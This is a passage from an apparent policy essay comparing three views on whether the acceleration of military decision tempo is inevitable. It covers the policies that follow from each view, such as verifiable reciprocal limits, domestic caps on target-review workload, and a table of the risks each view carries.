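Someone who accepts strong inevitability sees little point in any limit on tempo, because a government that adopts one will abandon it or lose. On this view, governments should build faster systems and make them robust with realistic testing, backup communications and defences against false data. Automatic stops could still be useful as protection against malfunctions.

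If conditional inevitability is right, enforceable limits would remove the pressure to accelerate, so diplomacy is worth the effort. The best candidates are limits that both sides can check, such as distances between ships or separate storage for warheads. A government would keep the ability to speed up in case the other side cheated. It would also check whether a rival could exploit each domestic rule. A rival could exploit a mandatory pause in air defence but would gain very little from an hour-long review before a strike on a warehouse.

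On the view that acceleration is a choice, a government can act without waiting for international talks or for China. It can cap each reviewer's workload, allow more time to review riskier targets and rebuild the teams that look for civilians. It can also relax a cap quickly if the drawbacks prove too great, although in the first hours of a war even a quick change may come too late.

| View | What follows | Error it risks |
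|---|---|---|
| **Strong inevitability** | Build faster, and make the systems robust against faults and deception | Giving up safeguards that cost little, and provoking the race it predicts |
| **Conditional inevitability** | Seek reciprocal limits that each side can check | Waiting for a rival's consent to fix problems at home, or trusting a limit that nobody can verify |
| **Choice** | Set limits at home now | Delaying a decision in which speed really matters, or adopting a limit so weak that it changes nothing |
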